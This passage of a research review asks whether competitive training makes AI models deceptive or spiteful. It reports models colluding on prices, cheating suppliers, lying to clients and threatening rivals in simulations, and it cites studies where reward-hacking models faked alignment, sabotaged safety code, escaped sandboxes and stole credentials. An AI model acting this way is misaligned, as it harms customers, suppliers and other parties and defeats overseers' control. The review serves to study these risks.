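This is plausible when clients can't check anything. But the Bidding Arena did not measure $q$, because no bidder that had learned to deceive ever competed against a reliably honest one. There was also no population for a newcomer to enter. One bidder revised its strategy once, against an opponent that did not adapt. That is a step towards a best response, but we can't infer from it where repeated revision by both sides would lead.

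The answer would also depend on how often the client catches lies. Suppose the client catches a lie with probability $d$ and then gives the contract to the honest bidder. The liar then wins $q(1-d)$ of its contests against honest bidders. If $q$ is 0.8, lying stops being stable once the client catches more than 37.5% of lies. Real clients can ask for references and leave bad reviews, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation may not capture the effects of reputation.

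### Debating under threat of removal

The remaining experiments changed only the situation or instructions given to an already trained model. They show how models behave when asked to compete, but no model learned from winning or losing.

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had four leading models work on a shared task over several rounds. In the competitive version, the instructions described the discussion as a zero-sum game with one winner and said the loser would "be removed from the platform". A language model then rated each contribution for exaggerated claims about its author, inflammatory language, attacks on others and flattery. The table gives the combined score for this behaviour (lower is better), followed by the quality of the work, measured by accuracy for the search questions and by a factuality score from 0 to 1 for the other two tasks.

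| Task | No threat | Threat | Threat and fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult search questions | 0.07; 24% | 0.19; 20% | 0.08; 10% |
| Research proposals | 0.25; 0.28 | 1.15; 0.10 | 0.55; 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27; 0.50 | 1.18; 0.26 | 0.71; 0.36 |

The threat had a much larger effect on the research proposals and essays, where no answer is clearly right. The debaters mostly exaggerated the value of their own proposals. In the search task, accuracy fell only from 24% to 20%, and it was 23% with ten debaters under the same threat.

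A fair judge, which scored each proposal and suggested improvements after every round, reduced the boasting and hostility but did not always improve the work, and it halved accuracy on the search questions. Ma and colleagues suggest that it made the debaters agree too early and discouraged the speculative guesses that a hard search requires. A judge that favoured particular debaters produced more flattery. When the debaters voted on which proposal was worst, they behaved better overall, but over successive rounds they became more likely to criticise a rival to save themselves.

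The instructions introduced a single winner and the threat of removal together, so we can't tell which mattered. The models may also have been imitating threatened contestants in human stories. Ma and colleagues describe each debater's goal with a formula that adds a reward for winning to a reward for doing the task, but they did not train any model on it.

### Why rival sellers cooperate

Only one bidder can win a given contract, but two sellers can both earn more from their customers by raising prices together. Such a cartel is similar to an alliance in Diplomacy, where two players gain at a third's expense.

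In Vending-Bench Arena, a contest created by the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, each AI model runs a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year and can email its competitors. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol competed with Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

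Suppose 90 customers a day each buy one bottle from the cheapest machine, customers split equally between machines that tie for the lowest price, and no machine runs out of stock. The daily profits are as follows.

| Prices | Sol | Each rival | All three sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at $1.51 | $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.90 |
| All at $2.15 | $19.50 | $19.50 | $58.50 |
| Sol at $2.14, rivals at $2.15 | $57.60 | $0 | $57.60 |
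| All at $2.14 | $19.20 | $19.20 | $57.60 |

Raising the price from $1.51 to $2.15 earns the sellers $57.60 more a day, all of it paid by the customers. The contest is zero-sum only if we count the customers, who have no part in the negotiations. But once the sellers have agreed on a price, each can take the others' customers by charging a cent less.

Whether it pays to keep such an agreement depends on how long it would last. Suppose $n$ sellers share a profit of $\Pi$ each round, and another round follows with probability $\delta$. A seller that undercuts takes almost all of $\Pi$ once, after which its rivals cut their prices to cost for good and nobody earns anything. Keeping the agreement is better if

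$$\frac{\Pi/n}{1-\delta}\ge\Pi,\qquad\text{or }\ \delta\ge1-\frac1n.$$

Three sellers can sustain collusion only if the chance of another round is at least 67%. For eight sellers, the chance must be at least 87.5%, so larger groups should find collusion harder to maintain.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game of this kind with three to eight agents. Every agent paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents could talk privately, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One argued that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny.

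Anthropic calls both outcomes collusion, but the evidence is better for the agents that could talk. Sellers in fierce competition also end up with identical prices, because nobody can afford to charge more than the cheapest. To tell collusion from competition, we would need to know how far above 10 the matched prices were, which Anthropic does not report. It also does not report the number of runs, or whether groups of eight colluded as readily as groups of three. Anthropic suggests that agents might coordinate without talking because similar models in similar situations tend to make the same choices. A market with several different models might behave differently.

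### Which models formed cartels

Vending-Bench Arena usually puts different models together. The table summarises four contests from 2026.

| Month | Models | Collusion |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 and three rivals | Opus 4.6 recruited all three into a cartel |
| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 proposed it, Opus 4.8 accepted and GPT-5.5 never did |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 | Sol proposed a minimum price, then broke the agreement |
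| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None |

The February result comes from a summary on the website Claude World. The June and September results come from Andon Labs' own posts, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Both of these samples are small, with five runs in June and four in September.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that the model fixed prices less often than its predecessors and showed none of their other deceptive behaviour. But in one run, it agreed to a price deal, raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%, and later noted that the collusion had "held perfectly". It also frequently threatened competitors with a price war if they lowered their prices.

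Models also gave different reasons for refusing to collude. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. Opus 4.8 tended to write that collusion might be against the rules and bring a penalty. If these written reasons reflect what drove the choices, a model that refuses for fear of a penalty might collude when it expects none.

Fable 5 was more likely to collude than Opus 4.8. In one run it described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it as "market stabilization". In separate business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many messages to other agents, which gave it more opportunities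 to collude. Andon Labs found that even after allowing for this, it was more than twice as likely to use a message for coordination.

A model that refuses to fix prices may still cheat its suppliers. In September, all three models deceived theirs. According to Andon Labs, Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms it had already agreed to, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Suppliers, like customers, do not compete in the contest between the machines, and a model can raise its balance at their expense without help from its competitors.

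### Would training on the results reinforce this?

Collusion and deception did not reliably go with success in the Arena, which suggests that training on it might not reliably reward them. Fable 5 finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, although it was the only one of the three to propose price-fixing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier said that GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). Altman has an obvious interest in that comparison, but Andon Labs independently reported that GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to collude.

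These results don't show whether collusion helped. The models also differ in other abilities, such as negotiating with suppliers and keeping their machines stocked, and a cartel may have helped a weak model lose by less. We also don't know whether breaking the July agreement was profitable. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had the highest average balance in that contest, $11,182. But Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists the same figure as the model's average when running a machine alone, so it may not be a result from the contest.

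Whether training rewards collusion would also depend on the reward rule. A summary of Anthropic's safety testing, *Andon Labs*, quotes Arena instructions that threatened less profitable agents with shutdown. Under such a rule, a cartel that raises every seller's profit equally gives nobody an advantage, but a seller can move up the ranking by undercutting the others after they agree. Training each model on its own profit would instead reward the cartel, as long as its members kept to the agreement.

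Rewarding profit can also have less dramatic effects. On November 30, 2026, Andon Labs had three models launch 15 real businesses, each with $1,000, and run them for 77 hours. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every business lost money and that GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales. It had spent only $65 per business on advertising, so training on that ranking would have reinforced doing very little.

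Andon Labs believes models misbehave because their training environments reward it. This may be right, but the Arena can't test it because the finished models it compares differ in many ways besides the rewards used to train them. A proper test would involve training copies of one model, some against rivals and others alone, and comparing how they treat customers and suppliers. The choice of rivals would probably affect the result, since a model that proposes a cartel gains nothing from a competitor like GPT-5.5 that always refuses.

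## Whether competitive training leaves a lasting wish to harm rivals

A model that learned to undercut, block or mislead its competitors may have done so only because it was rewarded, or it may also have come to want them to fail. Both explanations fit its behaviour during the contest, but they predict different behaviour afterwards, when the same model schedules meetings or negotiates for a customer and is no longer rewarded for harming others.

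### Telling spite from a habit

Habit is a third explanation, between these two. An agent that has fired its beam at every rival for millions of steps may keep firing in a new game where this gains it nothing. The table shows how the three explanations could be told apart.

| Why the agent harms others | Harm earns reward | Harm earns nothing | Harm costs the agent reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a means to reward | Harms | Has no reason to harm | Does not harm |
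| From habit | Harms | Often harms | Harms until further training corrects it |
| From spite | Harms | Harms | Harms if the cost is low enough |

Psychologists express such preferences as an angle called social value orientation. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) defines it on a circle, with an agent's own reward on one axis and the average reward of the others on the other axis. We can write an agent with angle $\theta$ as maximising

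$$U=\cos\theta\cdot r_{\text{own}}+\sin\theta\cdot\bar r_{\text{others}}.$$

At 0°, $U$ depends only on the agent's own reward, and at 45° it gives equal weight to the others' average reward. At −45°, $U$ is proportional to the agent's own reward minus that average, which is the relative reward. Training on relative reward therefore rewards an agent for acting as if its angle were −45°. Its angle after that reward is removed is an open question.

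### Spite in evolution

In biology, spite means behaviour that reduces the reproduction of both the actor and the victim. W. D. Hamilton took it up in a 1970 paper, *Selfish and Spiteful Behaviour in an Evolutionary Model*. According to Psychology Wiki, he asked whether harm to another organism must always be a by-product of something else. Suppose a gene leads its carrier to give up $C$ offspring so that a victim loses $H$. In Hamilton's theory, the gene spreads if

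$$-rH>C,$$

where $r$ is the relatedness between the two, measured against the population average. The left side is positive only if $r$ is negative, so the victim must be less likely than average to carry the gene.

In a small population, this is true of everybody else. An individual's relatedness to itself is 1, and the average over the whole population, including itself, is 0 by definition. If nobody is otherwise related, each of the other $N-1$ individuals must have $r=-1/(N-1)$, and the condition becomes

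$$\frac{H}{N-1}>C.$$

The same condition determines whether harming one rival is worthwhile under relative reward. The victim must lose more than ten times what the actor loses in a population of 11, and more than a thousand times in a population of 1,001. The advantage shrinks as the population grows because every unharmed competitor also benefits from the victim's loss, while only the actor loses anything by causing it.

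Schaffer reached the same conclusion through game theory. In his model, stable behaviour becomes more spiteful as the population shrinks. If the population is infinite and its members meet in pairs, the model reduces to the ordinary theory, in which players care only about their own payoffs.

Evolution could also favour preferences that make conflict more likely. Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, applied Schaffer's concept to small groups such as neighbouring countries. They found that evolutionarily stable preferences lead players to reject some peaceful divisions that self-interested players would accept. Suppose two equally strong countries dispute a territory worth 1, and war would cost each of them 0.2. Each expects $0.5-0.2=0.3$ from fighting, so a self-interested country accepts any share above 30%. A country that judges outcomes by its lead over the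 other expects a lead of zero from war, so it rejects any share below half, and two such countries can agree only on an equal split.

### Four ways that training could produce spite

Macé and colleagues count general malice, vengefulness and hostility towards a particular group as spite. They describe four ways machine learning might produce it.

Spite can benefit an agent by committing it to refuse low offers. Suppose one agent proposes how to split ten coins, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A selfish responder accepts a single coin. A responder that values its own coins minus half of the proposer's would refuse three coins, because $3-3.5=-0.5$, but accept four, because $4-3=1$. A proposer that knows this has to offer four, but one that doesn't offers a single coin, and both agents end up with nothing. Macé and colleagues note that in formal models, selection does not favour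 spiteful preferences if other agents can't observe them.

Spite may also be a direct proxy for reward, and here competitive training matters most. Let an agent value its own reward $r_1$ with weight $a$ and its rival's loss with weight $b$. In a two-player zero-sum game, $r_2=-r_1$, so

$$a\,r_1-b\,r_2=(a+b)\,r_1.$$

In a zero-sum game, an agent that wants only to win and one that wants only its rival to lose would choose the same moves. The reward therefore cannot favour either motive, though one may be easier for a network to learn. Scoring players relative to each other is more worrying in a game where both could gain, because the reward then favours the spiteful policy.

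A third source is human data, since a model that imitates people who retaliate at their own expense may learn to do the same. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a third of the people making choices placed negative weight on another person's payoff, although concern for others was the norm and strategic competitiveness may explain part of the result. Macé and colleagues think that vengefulness is widespread in humans but that a general willingness to impose large costs on others is rare. They cite evidence that people take revenge even on partners they know they won't meet again, when it has no deterrent effect. Language models may have learned this too. *Outraged AI* (2025) reports that they put emotion ahead of cost when enforcing fairness. Models could learn spite this way without competitive training, so finding it in a language model would not show that competition had caused it.

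Finally, spite may come from a failure to generalise correctly. Suppose agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. If nobody betrays anybody, the punishment never happens, so training doesn't correct its severity. The Diplomacy agents that kept 99.8% of their agreements illustrate how rarely such a threat may be triggered. An agent trained this way may punish far too harshly when it first encounters a real betrayal, perhaps one caused by a misunderstanding.

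Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because they expect agents to protect their preferences, which would make spite more persistent as a preference than as a tactic. But they are unsure whether developers could influence the preferences of an AI they no longer controlled in other respects. Rules of thumb learned early in training, such as "harm others in this kind of situation", may later become goals. Developers would then have to predict which rules an AI will learn early and which of those will last. Alternatively, the order of training may hardly matter, and the final goal may depend on the reward and on what networks learn most easily. In that case, a reward that encourages less spite might still help.

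### Selection by developers and customers

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, extends this worry to selection outside the training algorithm. Developers, customers and regulators also select models when they decide which ones to copy, buy or ban. Hammond and colleagues argue that aggression, dishonesty, vengefulness and spite towards outsiders could spread if models are chosen for outperforming one another, or if their tasks put them in direct conflict over a limited resource.

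Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had language models play a social dilemma over several generations, with later agents able to inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude models kept cooperating at a rate of about 80–90%, while GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini was often below 60%. Because the same selection rule had quite different effects on different models, it is hard to predict from a reward rule alone what competition will do to a model that already has habits.

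Hammond and colleagues ask whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance, and whether any such effect survives further training or appears in other tasks. In early 2025, they considered these questions largely unanswered.

### The experiment nobody has published

Researchers could test directly for a lasting wish to harm rivals by training two copies of one model on the same games, rewarding one for its relative score and the other for its own points. They would then offer both models choices outside the games. For example, a model could take 5 points while a stranger also gets 5, or take 4 so that the stranger gets nothing. If there were no ranking, no future meeting and nothing to punish, only spite or habit would explain choosing the second option.

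The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Macé and colleagues' argument, reported in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* that its researchers had investigated whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games generalises to spitefulness, and that the work was unpublished. The publications listed in its *Summer Update 2026* do not include the work, but we can't infer anything from that because the organisation also lost staff and moved its focus to malevolent personas.

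Other researchers have trained suitable models without running the test. The SPIRAL models, for instance, learned to trade under a zero-sum reward, and it would be fairly easy to test how they trade when their trades aren't scored.

The bidders in Ying and colleagues' simulation carried their deceptive strategies into nine new scenarios, but all nine were contests, and only the bidders' instructions had changed. The researchers also examined the bidders' written reflections. After revising its strategy without guidance, Gemini explicitly chose to deceive in 80% of turns, and when asked to assess its own claims, it recognised every false one. After the researchers had encouraged it to deceive, it failed to acknowledge about a third of its false claims. The bidders therefore lied deliberately, but they did so to win a contract, and nothing in the results suggests that they valued the other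 bidder's loss.

An experiment with simpler agents suggests that exploitative behaviour can disappear when it no longer earns reward. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes agents that learned to adapt to their partner during a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A second set of agents trained against them and learned to extort them. When two extortionists then played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, both within a game and through further training. Their extortion therefore looks more like a means to reward than a lasting preference, though the result doesn't show what they would have done in a new setting with no further training.

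Cooperative training may carry over too. *You Only Align Once* (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model to cooperate in one game, then put it into Sugarscape, a simulated world where agents trade and compete for resources. Both the trained and untrained populations started at −0.8 on a scale of how cooperative the agents considered themselves. The trained agents moved 0.046 towards cooperation and the untrained ones 0.002. The difference is in the expected direction but small, and training a model on examples of cooperation differs from rewarding it for winning.

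### What existing measures of cooperation miss

Researchers have measured cooperation in language models much more often than spite. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), 25 models played 38 games. Their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over four generations, the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

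A cooperation rate of 1.5% is not evidence of spite, because a selfish player would also refuse to cooperate. A high rate doesn't prove goodwill either, since the newest Google models kept cooperating in the repeated games until punishment was no longer possible, and then all of them defected. These tendencies, whatever their cause, change so much from one version to the next that it is hard to call them lasting.

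*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) comes closer to measuring spite, because the agents lost nothing by helping. Ten copies of a model worked on tasks that required information from one another. GPT-5-mini handled its own submissions well but had a response rate of only 45%, so it seems to have understood the game and still withheld information. An agent that was indifferent to the others might also withhold it. A test for spite would have to check whether a model accepts a loss to make another worse off.

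Researchers testing for a lasting wish to harm rivals would also need to give the actions neutral names. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models cooperated almost 100% of the time when the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", whatever the payoffs. When the actions were renamed "Circle" and "Square", the models chose an erratic mixture of the two. A model might likewise refuse an option labelled "harm the other player" but choose the same payoffs under another name.

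### When narrow training spreads

There is little direct evidence, so the best reason to take the worry seriously comes from training that didn't involve rivals. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, or earning reward by cheating on a task. They taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments that Anthropic used in production. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about malicious goals. It pretended to be aligned in 50% of responses on one test. When asked to work on safety research code, it attempted sabotage 12% of the time. Later safety training made it behave well in ordinary chats, but the misconduct persisted when it worked as an agent.

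Fine-tuning by example can have similar effects with very little data. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* reports that GPT-4.1, after training on examples of harmless cheating, fantasised about setting up a dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning models on as few as 36 items from personality questionnaires induced antisocial personas. In people, spitefulness correlates strongly with psychopathy and sadism, so a model that learned one of these traits from human writing might also acquire the others.

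Reinforcement learning without such preparation has given weaker results. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, followed up the Anthropic study in *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* and, as their title indicates, found some of the effect. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat in particular contexts, and sometimes found new ways to do so, but did not become more broadly misaligned.

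The most useful study for this question is Anthropic's own follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers trained a large model on 80 environments where they knew it could cheat. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key, even after it had described those systems as real. Before this training, the model did none of these things. Yet where there was no obvious grader, or no harmful way to score higher, the trained model appeared aligned. It had become willing to do serious harm for reward, apparently without wanting harm for its own sake. Competitive training could plausibly have the same effect, which would be dangerous even if the model had no wish to harm its rivals.

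### Is winning a game like cheating?

The analogy with reward hacking has an important limit, because training on cheating seems to cause wider misconduct by implying that the model is the kind of agent that breaks rules. MacDiarmid and colleagues largely prevented the wider misconduct by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model cheated just as often, but the cheating no longer led to sabotage elsewhere. Similarly, in earlier work, models trained to write insecure code did not become broadly misaligned if the user had asked for insecure code.

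Taking an opponent's piece in Stratego and bluffing in poker are both within the rules. On this account, training on such games should resemble training with permission to cheat, and its effects should spread little beyond the games. Training a model to win customers who can't check its claims, or to fool a judge with invented requirements, is much closer to reward hacking. If this is right, developers have more reason to worry about contests in persuasion than about board and card games, even though those games are more strictly zero-sum.

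A simpler reason not to worry about a program like KataGo is that it can only choose moves on a Go board and has no use for representing what its opponent wants beyond winning. Macé and colleagues say they would be less concerned if networks trained at length among other agents did not learn motives that depend on others' preferences. Even skills seem to transfer poorly between such settings. The hide-and-seek agents had built thousands of forts but were no better than beginners at building a shelter around a cylinder.

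Language models are different because they have already learned about rivalry, revenge and sportsmanship from human writing. With this knowledge, they could develop a general dislike of rivals, but they could also treat a contest as a role that ends with the game, as most people do. The model that behaved well without a grader suggests that they can separate contexts to some extent, but the Anthropic model that behaved well only in chats shows that the boundary may not be where developers want it.

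Competitive training clearly teaches agents to harm rivals when doing so is rewarded, and these habits probably carry over to similar contests. No published experiment has found that it gives agents a preference for others' loss. The evidence does not support a numerical estimate of the risk.

### Changing what training rewards

Macé and colleagues' first proposal, selecting models on absolute performance, removes the reward for harming others in games where everyone could do well. It changes nothing in a zero-sum game, because a player's score already falls by whatever its rival gains. It also leaves ordinary motives for conflict in place. The agents that shot each other over apples, for example, earned points only for their own apples. The drawback is losing the clearer training signal that led researchers to rank answers. That drawback is worth accepting mainly when candidates can affect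 one another, which separately written answers can't.

Developers could also add a reward for others' success. Suppose two agents are scored on their own points minus the other's, and one can give up 1 point to make the other lose 3. If we add $w$ times the other's points to its reward, the act changes the reward by

$$-1+3(1-w),$$

which is negative once $w$ is above two thirds. In a strictly zero-sum game, however, the same bonus turns a reward of $r_1$ into $(1-w)r_1$. A small $w$ only shrinks the reward, $w=1$ removes it, and anything larger trains the agent to lose. Where the bonus does work, it can leave agents defenceless against greedy partners, as summed rewards did in Trust-and-Split.

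Developers can avoid the problem by replacing zero-sum games with other tasks, if those tasks teach the same skills. They may do so for general reasoning, since one small model improved about as much from copying solutions to ordinary problems as from copying SPIRAL's games. But self-play provides an opponent that improves with the learner, and nobody has found a substitute for that in Go or Stratego. Macé and colleagues would remove zero-sum games except in safety methods such as debate, which depend on opposed rewards. They would also remove games like Chicken, in which a reputation for recklessness makes others back down.

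A developer could instead keep the games and add training to counteract their effects. Hammond and colleagues suggest a series of environments that demand increasingly complex cooperation, along with tests that tempt a model to betray others when it seems to be unobserved. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The improvement extended beyond the areas used in training and held up under adversarial pressure. These results are encouraging, but they don't show whether such training would undo a habit learned from competition or only hide it in familiar situations.

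### Would a less spiteful agent be easier to exploit?

All these changes raise the worry that an agent without spite will get worse deals. In the coin-splitting example, the spiteful responder received four coins and the selfish responder received one. A company might therefore prefer a spiteful model for negotiating with other companies' models.

Macé and colleagues take this seriously but expect the effect to be small, because other agents can respond to a change in a model's preferences only if they know about it, and they may have chosen a bargaining strategy beforehand. This argument is weaker for models that anyone can download or query. A rival could test a copy thousands of times before negotiating and soon learn the smallest offer it accepts. The researchers who beat KataGo similarly practised against a frozen version of it.

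An agent can deter exploitation without spite, though, as the reciprocal models of Piche and colleagues did. Hammond and colleagues regard vengefulness as a crude way to sustain cooperation and prefer punishments calibrated to avoid needless damage. But a fair punishment and a spiteful one can look the same to an observer. One way to distinguish them would be to let a model give up points to punish a partner that will never find out and never play again. A model that punishes only to deter should then keep its points.
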